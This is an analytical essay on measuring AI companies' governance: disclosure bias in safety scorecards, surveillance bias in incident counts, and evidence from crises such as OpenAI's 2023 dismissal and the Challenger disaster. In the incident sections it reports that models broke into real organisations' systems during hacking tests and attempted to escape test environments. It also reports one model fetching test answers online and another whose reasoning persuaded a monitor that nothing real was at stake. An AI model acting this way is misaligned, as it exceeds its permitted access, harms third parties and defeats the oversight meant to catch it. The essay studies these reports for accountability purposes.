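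Even as a measure of disclosure, the fall in the average overstates the change. The team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025 and deliberately made some stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 9 are unchanged. The set of companies changed too, though seven of the nine companies in both editions also scored lower. The clearest evidence of a real decline is a company no longer answering a question that stayed much the same. In 2024, for example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it did not name one.

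In response to the index's requests in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A scorer who relied on published documents would have missed it. Companies have since become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, states on its results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% did in 2025.

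Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the rest. To find out why, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log or open model weights. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. So the companies that cooperate are more open even where outsiders can check, but by much less than a factor of two. A good part of their overall lead seems to come from information that outsiders couldn't have found. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, the lead was just as large in the domain that depends least on the companies' help.

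Scorers also miss things that are public. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the team compared its own search with an AI agent's. The agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the human searchers found more on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to weed out. A team that searches one company's website more thoroughly than another's can therefore change the scores on several indicators, even if neither company has changed what it does or publishes.

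Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 safety index, and they rank in a similar order on both. The rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. We would expect this if openness were being mistaken for good governance, but also if well-governed companies tended to be open. DeepSeek fits the pattern worst, ranking fourth of the eight on transparency and seventh on safety, so reviewers clearly don't base safety grades on openness alone.

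### Whether disclosure is itself good governance

Defenders of these scorecards reasonably reply that a company that publishes its rules lets outsiders check them, and that submitting to checks is part of being well governed.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Reviewers could spot this because the companies had published the pledges. A company with a secret framework could weaken it without anyone outside knowing. Scrutiny can also force companies to publish documents. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticizing the company.

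I think the argument from scrutiny justifies giving disclosure its own mark, but only one. Suppose a scorecard gives 20 points each for a body that can stop a release, a named owner for each risk, an outside audit, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure. Two companies have the first four, but only one publishes anything. A scorer who knew the facts would give the open company 100 and the closed one 80. A scorer who gives zero wherever nothing is published would give the closed company 0. The argument from scrutiny justifies the 20 points lost for disclosure, but the other 80 are lost because the scorer treats missing evidence as a missing practice.

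Public scrutiny also restrains companies only if outsiders can check their claims and the companies care about being caught. The institute can't verify most company claims, and four companies retreated from their pause pledges even though the public could see it.

### How to code the evidence

The simplest remedy is to stop putting different facts into the same cell. Control links already need separate entries for what a company has written and what anyone has seen work. An analyst should do the same for every practice and add a third column for disclosure:

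- *Written policy*: whether the company has a rule, whoever revealed it.
- *Evidence of use*: whether anyone has seen people follow the rule, break it or override it.
- *Disclosure*: what the company itself has made public about the practice.

The third column can follow the example of *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of how companies document changes to models after release. A low score in that scorecard means that public evidence is missing, and *Silent Updates* states explicitly that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct.

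Here is how the three columns would look for whistleblowing at four companies, using the findings in the Summer 2026 edition:

| Company | Written policy | Evidence of use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shown | Reviewers cite one alleged firing | Full policy published |
| Meta | Shown | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement | Partial |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | Retaliation against one whistleblower | No policy published |
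| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | No policy published |

The grades for the whole governance domain are C for OpenAI, D+ for Meta, D- for Alibaba Cloud and F for DeepSeek. The domain also covers company structure, so whistleblowing doesn't fully explain the grades. Still, DeepSeek has the lowest grade of the four and is the only one with no reported case against it. A reader who sees only the grades would probably assume that something had gone wrong at DeepSeek, but the columns show that outsiders know almost nothing about what happens there.

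Coding a practice as "absent" requires positive evidence that it doesn't exist. Without evidence either way, the right code is "unknown". An analyst can code the OpenAI advisory group's power to block a release as absent, because the company's framework leaves that decision to its leadership. It is unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment without the executives, so the right code there is "unknown". For the four companies without a published framework, an analyst can code the framework as absent in the disclosure column, but should code the practices it might have described as unknown.

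A governance map is more useful if it records how a company failed to answer. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged 30 gaps and gave specific reasons for some, such as the danger that details of its computing and model design would help competitors. Someone at these companies considered the question, and a company that calls its computing figures a trade secret presumably has them. A refusal is therefore more informative than an unanswered email, though how much more depends on the motives for silence discussed earlier. The index's team also gives credit when a company explains that it doesn't hold a fact and names the supplier that does. A governance map could use "not held" in the same way.

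Companies choose their own definitions when left alone. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what developers publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning, found that Anthropic reports several of the same measures as OpenAI but defines them differently, so readers can't easily compare the results. An analyst can avoid this by asking every company the same question in the same words, such as "Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes?" The possible answers need definitions too. The audit defined only the two ends of its 1 to 5 scale, which left the middle scores to the scorers' judgement.

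In 2025 the transparency index began including a sample answer with each question, which made companies' answers much easier to compare. But companies copy the sample. IBM's answers mirror its formatting almost everywhere, and a polished answer in the right format is not evidence that a company follows the policy it describes.

Asking everyone the same questions doesn't remove the bias if only some of them reply. The analyst should therefore score each company twice, once on public evidence alone and once with the survey answers added. The institute already marks survey answers in the sheets it gives its reviewers, so it could do this without collecting anything new. If a company's lead appears only in the second set of scores, the survey may have produced it. (Each "unknown" also turns a single score into a range.)

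A missing voluntary document is weaker evidence about a company's governance where the law already requires something similar. Chinese rules require companies to file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before deployment, and a company can do both without posting a framework on its website. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute cautioned that its index scores companies on norms of self-governance and information sharing that are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It has since given its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law for each domain.

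This context can explain why a company has published nothing about a practice, but it doesn't show that the practice exists. The institute also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so a legally required security assessment may not cover, for example, whether a model could escape human control. The analyst should record the legal duty in a note beside the three columns and leave the practice as "unknown" until evidence shows that the company has complied. The same note is useful for American and European companies, because a framework that California law requires a company to publish is weaker evidence of a habit of openness than one it published voluntarily.

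Scorers may disagree more about companies that disclose more. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found this pattern among three agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, using 30,700 yearly observations of 5,637 firms from 2004 to 2016. To check whether disclosure was the cause, they also looked at countries and stock exchanges that had made it mandatory. Disagreement about firms there tended to rise afterwards, compared with disagreement about firms elsewhere.

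Their explanation is that agencies use similar rules of thumb when a firm doesn't disclose information. If the issue is important in the industry, they assume the firm does badly, and if it's minor, they assume the firm is average. Once the firm publishes its injury rate, for example, each agency has to judge for itself whether the number is good. So when raters agree about a company that discloses little, they may only have made the same guess.

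This effect may not carry over to AI companies. In the study, it came mainly from the environmental and social ratings. Christensen and colleagues suggest that governance was different because investors had debated good corporate governance for decades and had written codes for it. Frontier developers have no code that old for deciding when to release a model, so the people who score them may behave more like the environmental raters. However, the AI Safety Index's reviewers disagreed about the silent companies, apparently because they had no shared rule for handling missing evidence.

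Organizations that publish scorecards should tell scorers how to handle missing evidence and report how much their grades varied. The AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so readers can't tell whether an F came from seven people who agreed or from a few who had no evidence and guessed differently.

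## Comparing reported faults when some companies look harder and disclose more

Scorecards make open companies look better than they are, while incident counts make them look worse. In an invented example, Company A has 20 faults in a year. Its staff detect 80% of them and it discloses 75% of those, so 12 become public. Company B has 60 faults, detects 30% and discloses 10% of those, so about 2 become public. B has three times as many faults as A, but anyone going by the public record would think A had six times as many.

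A's count of public faults also rises as A gets better at detecting them. If its staff had detected only 40% of the faults, 6 would have become public instead of 12. B has about a one in six chance of having no public faults that year.

An analyst who knew the percentages could calculate the true numbers. A publishes 60% of its faults (0.8 × 0.75), so 12 public faults imply 20 in all. This calculation is nearly useless for B because no outsider could tell whether B publishes 3% or 6% of its faults. Its 2 public faults imply about 67 in all at 3%, and about 33 at 6%.

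### Who looked and who told in the summer of 2026

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company said it had detected the attack itself but did not know whose model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

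Accounts differ on who at OpenAI noticed the activity and when. The July 21 post says the company's security team discovered it internally. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), an OpenAI security engineer told a conference in August that staff had caught one breakout but missed a second until after Hugging Face went public. The two statements may describe different stages of the same events. A mapper should keep both, since they lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI's own monitoring worked.

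OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Starting on July 23, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. All three happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on July 30 and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing, so without the search these incidents might never have been found.

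More disclosures followed within a week. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents found by two outside testers, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the models internet access. On August 5, Meta disclosed an incident in Irregular's tests.

Google was the last to disclose. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, again in Irregular's tests. Irregular had notified the relevant labs in late July. Google had contacted the affected companies, but it told the public only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google's reason was that it did not regard the episode as misalignment. Google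 said the model had mistaken real websites for part of the test and had then stopped.

Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies made separate announcements about what was largely one problem at one supplier. This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers. A tally of break-ins from Irregular's tests would have shown three for Anthropic and none for Google on September 1, and three for each by September 19. The tally would have changed because a newspaper had asked a question, as Google's models had done nothing new in between.

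Google's reason for keeping quiet is also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic at first judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and published them anyway. After a longer investigation, it largely withdrew that judgement. It now thinks its models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and it calls the behaviour misaligned. Google may be right about Gemini, but a company that publishes only what it has already classed as misalignment will leave out any misalignment it has mistaken for something else.

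None of the announcements or press reports above describes an incident at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, or a search by any of them of its own test records. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, appears only because an outsider caught its model cheating. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how Frontier Security, an American testing firm, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 model fetching the answers to a test from the internet, which did not involve a break-in. These companies may have had no incidents, or not searched for any, or searched and said nothing. A league table should therefore list all of them as "unknown" rather than zero.

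In early September, outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### The same problem in hospitals

Medical researchers call this distortion surveillance bias. Clinicians who test more patients find more disease, which makes their hospital look worse. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (2013), Bilimoria and colleagues looked for this bias in figures on blood clots after surgery, which Americans could use to compare hospitals. They took Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each ordered scans that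 can detect clots.

Hospitals in the highest group ordered about five times as many scans as those in the lowest (167 versus 32 per 1,000 discharges) and recorded nearly three times as many clots (13.5 versus 5.0 per 1,000, adjusted for differences between patients).

That result could arise simply because hospitals whose patients really do get more clots order more scans, so the researchers also ranked hospitals by signs of quality, such as accreditations. The top quarter gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8. Heavier scanning is a more plausible explanation than better prevention causing more clots, though perhaps the better hospitals took sicker patients in ways that the adjustment missed.

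The parallel with AI companies is good but incomplete. The researchers could use insurance claims to count scans at every hospital, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how often each one searches its test records. Doctors also agree fairly well on what a clot is, but AI companies don't yet agree on what an incident is. In both fields, looking harder turns up more minor cases as well as more serious ones. Scans find some clots that would never have troubled the patient, and searches of AI transcripts find some failed attempts that harmed nobody.

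### What a fault rate needs

Bilimoria's team could calculate a fault rate because they knew how many opportunities for a fault there were. Anthropic's review also gives this total. It found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

BTW Media objects to turning this number into a failure rate because it describes the scope of a search. The runs differed in model, test, configuration and date, and four of the six affected runs hit the same organisation. Counting incidents instead of affected runs gives a rate of one per 47,000 runs. Even if the three incidents were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000 because of chance alone.

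The numbers have also changed since July. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. The total is now seven runs, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the size of the missed set, so outsiders can't recalculate the original rate exactly. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

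Anthropic has published yet another figure for its newer model Opus 5.5. As Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not solve the task any other way. Here are the different rates side by side:

| Fault | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run that got into real systems | 141,006 test runs that could have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
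| Incident, counting repeated attacks on one target once | The same 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Run that got into real systems, with the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| Attempt to escape by Opus 5.5 | Tests designed so that only an escape would work | 1 in 67 |

All four figures come from one company, and the highest is about a million times the lowest. A writer could praise Anthropic by quoting the third row or alarm people by quoting the last. A comparison with another company needs a denominator that counts the same kind of opportunity. For break-ins during hacking tests, the first row has the best denominator of the four, though it still mixes runs in Irregular's faulty environment with runs that were much less likely to go wrong.

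The other companies' announcements don't include enough information to calculate an incident rate. Google confirmed three incidents but didn't give the number of runs. Three incidents in 3,000 comparable Gemini runs would be a rate of one in 1,000, while three in 300,000 would be one in 100,000, which is lower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's posts about Hugging Face and the outside testers also omit the number of runs its staff reviewed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports the problem in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but that is an upper limit across its customers, not a rate for any one of them.

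If a company reports no incidents and no search for them, its incident rate is unknown. Even a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of a low rate if the search is small. A company that reviewed 10,000 runs and found no incidents could still have a true rate as high as about one in 3,300. A company as fault-prone as Anthropic would have a 65% chance of finding nothing in the same search.

Publicly reported incidents are a small part of what the companies have seen. Mills reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers a wide range of behaviour, some of it from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The report doesn't divide the total between the two companies or give a figure for any rival,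 so it can't be used to compare companies. A reader who saw only the headline would rate OpenAI and Anthropic lower because they were investigating.

### The penalty on candour

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before most of the disclosures, and events in August largely supported their argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, then wrote to Meta with questions about its disclosure (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Google had received the same notice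 from Irregular as the other companies, but its incidents weren't public, so officials had nothing to ask it about.

The details a company volunteers can attract questions. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Representative Casar's office called the company's first reply insufficient. Among other things, the office asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These were good questions, as the fourth incident showed, but the office could ask about the 141,006 runs only because Anthropic had published that number.

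Hiding an incident can also harm a company if the incident is later exposed. If exposure does three times as much damage as disclosure, a company gains by hiding an incident whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. Google's chance of exposure was probably well above that, because a supplier, three competitors and several victims all knew something about the same defect. A fault that only a company's own staff have seen is much easier to hide. The public record therefore probably overrepresents faults that involve third parties relative to those that only staff know about.

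Some disclosures may help the company. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) quotes a computer scientist at Imperial College London who thought OpenAI's remarks about its model's hacking abilities also served as advertising. If companies often disclose incidents to advertise, they will be quicker to announce one in which a model did something technically impressive than one in which a manager ignored a warning. The second kind would be more useful to anyone mapping governance.

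OpenAI changed its disclosure rules on September 16. Any employee may now flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The company promises to report cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees can take a case to senior leadership if their colleagues decide against disclosing it.

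This gives a governance map a new control link, with leadership at the top of it again. It also affects the counting:

- OpenAI's public count should rise even if its models behave no worse, so an analyst shouldn't compare totals from before and after September 2026 as though they measured the same thing.
- Minor faults will tend to appear first. The cases with outside victims, which matter most, are on the track without a fixed deadline.
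- The deadlines don't help with faults that nobody has flagged. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI published that day dated from the previous October.

At every company, recent months will nearly always look better than they were, because staff haven't yet found or finished investigating everything that went wrong. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but its staff didn't find it until August.

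Anthropic has said it is setting up its own regular process, with criteria for what it reports and when. Legal duties could further reduce the penalty for reporting by making rivals report as well, though state reporting laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company does best by assessing less. They suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments learn about faults without punishing the companies that look for them. That would be good for safety but of limited use for a governance map, because combined figures would give analysts an industry-wide rate without letting them compare companies.

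Harm should still count against a company that discloses it. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. In the most serious of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. If disclosure cancelled a fault, a company could injure people, publish a frank post about it and keep a clean record.

A company can also disclose more faults because its models have more of them. The UK AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that went beyond the rules. According to Xinhua, 17 of them came from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same institute tested all seven models, so Anthropic's openness can't explain the difference. Mythos 5 also did worse in Anthropic's later experiments. In a simulated copy of one of the company's incidents,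 it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Surveillance bias is a reason to distrust raw counts, but not a reason to assume that the companies with the highest counts are no worse than the others.

### Recording and comparing the faults

The first step is to write down, for every fault on the map, how it came to light. The break-ins of 2026 look like this:

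| Fault | Who found it | Who first told the public | Cause the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI also credits its own team | Hugging Face | An unknown software flaw that the models exploited |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI model breaks into a website | Irregular | OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment |
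| Meta model breaks into a company | Irregular | Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | Irregular | The Wall Street Journal | Mistaken identity |

The last column needs as much care as the others. The bottom four rows all concern Irregular's tests, but the explanations range from a shared misunderstanding to an error by Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had never fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. An incident database that copies each developer's explanation will make Anthropic look more at fault than Meta for similar lapses, because Anthropic was more willing to take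 the blame.

The analyst also has to decide what to count. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and counts the later disclosures as the same incident, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A supplier would prefer a count of one. The analyst can avoid choosing by recording the cause, the affected organisations and the runs separately. This also keeps one faulty test setup from looking like a collapse of control at four companies.

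The next step is to compare rates, but only among companies whose denominators cover similar opportunities. At present this rules out nearly every comparison between developers. An analyst can still ask every company the question that Casar asked Anthropic and record who answers. Where there is no denominator, an accurate entry gives the count, lists the rate as "unknown", and notes whether the company has described any search for faults.

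Faults that outsiders found deserve extra weight, because finding them didn't depend on the company's willingness to look. They can also help estimate how many faults the company's own search misses. Suppose a company has published 20 faults, outsiders have independently found 10, and 5 of those 10 are among the company's 20. The company's list seems to include about half of all its faults, which suggests a total of about 40. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases are missing from disease registers. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous faults, as they probably do here.

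Outsiders aren't fully independent either. Irregular timed its account to follow its customers' public comments. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. Outside testers also choose which models to test, so they will find few faults at a company whose models they seldom test, however careless it is. The faults that outsiders did find should therefore count heavily, but a company shouldn't get much credit for a lack of such findings.

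Finally, a map should score a company's response separately from the fault itself. Four companies learned of Irregular's defect at roughly the same time, so we can fairly compare how long each took to tell the public. Anthropic took six days from finding its incidents, OpenAI six days from hearing about its own, Meta perhaps a week, and Google about seven weeks. Anthropic does well on this measure but badly on detection, since the July incidents went back to April and the fourth to January. The UK institute noticed the trouble in its tests three days after the tests began and contained it within about an hour.

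Repairs also belong under the response, with the usual distinction between those a company has described and those someone has seen work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after the incidents. Anthropic later tested some of its monitors on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. If a company had run the same check and kept the result private, the map would show one fewer known weakness for that company.

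## Allowing for crises that are visible and routine decisions that are not

A governance map should describe how a company usually decides things, but most of the evidence comes from the few occasions when its leaders fell out. If a safety team approves a model and the executives agree to release it, the company may well have a memo about the decision, but no outsider demands to see it and no insider gains by leaking it. When a board dismisses a chief executive, each side writes down its case and has a reason to tell it afterwards. Lawyers investigate, and if someone sues, a court can make witnesses answer questions under oath. A resignation leaves fewer documents, but someone who knows the company is then free to talk about it.

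### What one crisis revealed about OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

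New records of those five days have kept appearing since. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that the full report remained private. That year Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, which began in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Musk, Sutskever and the chair of OpenAI's board among the witnesses.

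Much of the testimony concerned the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that former director Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest.

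All this is good evidence of who prevails at OpenAI under pressure. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, so it had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors used that power but could not make the dismissal last. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounts that the dismissal coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares. Staff sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to restore the status quo, and the directors who opposed him stepped down. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

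A map of OpenAI in 2023 should include a major investor and the employees who could threaten to leave, though an organisation chart would probably leave both out. The entry needs a date because OpenAI has since changed its directors and corporate structure.

The crisis is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI decides on an ordinary release. According to the company's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. TechCrunch, however, counts a safety lapse among the red flags that led to it. Microsoft had offered a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That internal body, separate from the board of directors, reviewed models before release. Both accounts could be true if the directors worried less about the model's danger than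 about whether they could trust what they were told. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that the model itself did not pose a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents.

The trial also revealed details of one ordinary release review. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters (2026) reports the testimony of OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need Deployment Safety Board review. She checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the review.

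Murati's account is more useful for mapping release decisions than most of the testimony about the dismissal. If she is right, the review was not automatic, and in this case it depended on one executive double-checking what another had said. But her account covers only one model, and Musk's lawyers had a particular reason to ask about it. Axios describes how they used cross-examination to attack Altman's credibility, and a release on which Altman, Murati and Kwon had all agreed would not have helped them do that.

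Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on May 18 the jury found Musk had sued too late. It therefore never reached the merits or settled whose account was right. An analyst should record Murati's account as sworn testimony from one participant, alongside Altman's general denial.

Many witnesses have given accounts, but they mostly describe one dispute at one company. Ten people's memories of the same dismissal help an analyst understand that dismissal but don't provide other cases to study. A company whose directors have never publicly fallen out with its chief executive has no comparable record, however well or badly it is governed. This imbalance may grow. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).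 If that case reaches discovery, it could bring out records that bear more directly on safety decisions, but those records would also be OpenAI's.

### Which events reach the news

Sociologists who count protests from newspaper reports have studied a similar problem for decades. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reviews this work and distinguishes selection bias in which events newspapers cover from description bias in how accurately they report those events.

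Newspapers are more likely to cover a protest if it is large, violent or close to their offices, if police or counter-demonstrators turn up, or if its subject is already in the news. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) compared civil disorders reported in newspapers across the United States in 1968 and 1969 with those reported in the New York Times and the Washington Post. The two national papers together covered fewer than half of the disorders, and they were more likely to cover the more intense ones.

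Low coverage need not be a problem. Earl and colleagues point out that a sample of 5% of events would be enough if it were representative. Someone studying an AI company could likewise learn a lot from 5% of its decisions if they had not been chosen for being dramatic or flattering.

Description bias has less effect on reports of who did what, where and when, which tend to be accurate though often incomplete, than on journalists' impressions and inferences. For the OpenAI crisis, the dates and the names of those who left are well established, but the reasons are still disputed after a law firm's review and a trial. Earl and colleagues also cite a finding that arrests and violence draw coverage away from what the protesters wanted. Something similar happened with the India episode, which most people who have heard of it will know as a detail in a story about Altman's character.

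One standard remedy is to combine several newspapers, which can add events that one paper missed and a second account of events that both covered. In one European project that used two papers, half the events appeared in both and a quarter appeared in each paper alone. For AI companies, a second newspaper's report on the same trial adds only another account, so an analyst needs a different kind of source to add decisions. Earl and colleagues recommend other kinds of data for questions about leadership and internal decision-making, which are the questions a governance map has to answer.

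Incident databases reflect the press's choices about what to cover. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports that people submit, most of them news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies entirely on news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and that the monitor identifies incidents reported by reputable international outlets.

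A company's decision to delay a release for two weeks rarely generates an article, so it rarely enters either database. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a share of the coverage. Such trends are also hard to interpret, because a theme's share can grow when there are more incidents of that kind or when editors become more interested in them.

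Description bias can also increase when a news article becomes a database entry. The monitor's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, has an AI-generated summary that combines incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Hugging Face is the only target it names, so a reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked it, when only OpenAI's had. The entry classifies the industry, the type of harm and the affected parties, but none of its categories covers who approved the test.

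### The routine decisions behind the Challenger disaster

Leaving routine decisions off the map can do damage because they can matter more than the crisis. The best-known evidence for this comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after take-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber-like seal called an O-ring had failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. The shuttle launched in cold weather, and managers appeared to have ignored engineers' warnings about the cold.

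The presidential commission's report led to news stories about managers who broke the rules. Vaughan started from the same idea, she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. After months with the commission's report and about 5,000 pages of testimony, she realised that the supposed violations had been consistent with NASA's rules. The attention to the managers had obscured how engineers and managers had together, over years, repeatedly accepted damage to the O-rings as a tolerable risk.

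Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how this could happen without anyone hiding anything:

- After a flight with O-ring damage, the next often came back with less damage or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem.
- When a flight had damage outside the accepted range, the circumstances seemed so unusual that nobody expected them to recur.
- Eventually damage became so common that it looked like a sign of the shuttle working as predicted.

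Each safe return made the next approval easier. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, where the accepted problem was foam debris.

NASA had a formal procedure for catching such problems. Its Flight Readiness Review was an adversarial, four-tier examination of the engineering risks before each launch. But the upper tiers depended on the project groups for their information, so the review ratified the judgement it was supposed to test. A governance map of NASA in 1985 would have shown a written procedure and plenty of evidence that people followed it, but not this dependence. An analyst of an AI company should therefore ask where its reviewers get their evidence, and whether they have ever reached a different conclusion from the team that built the model.

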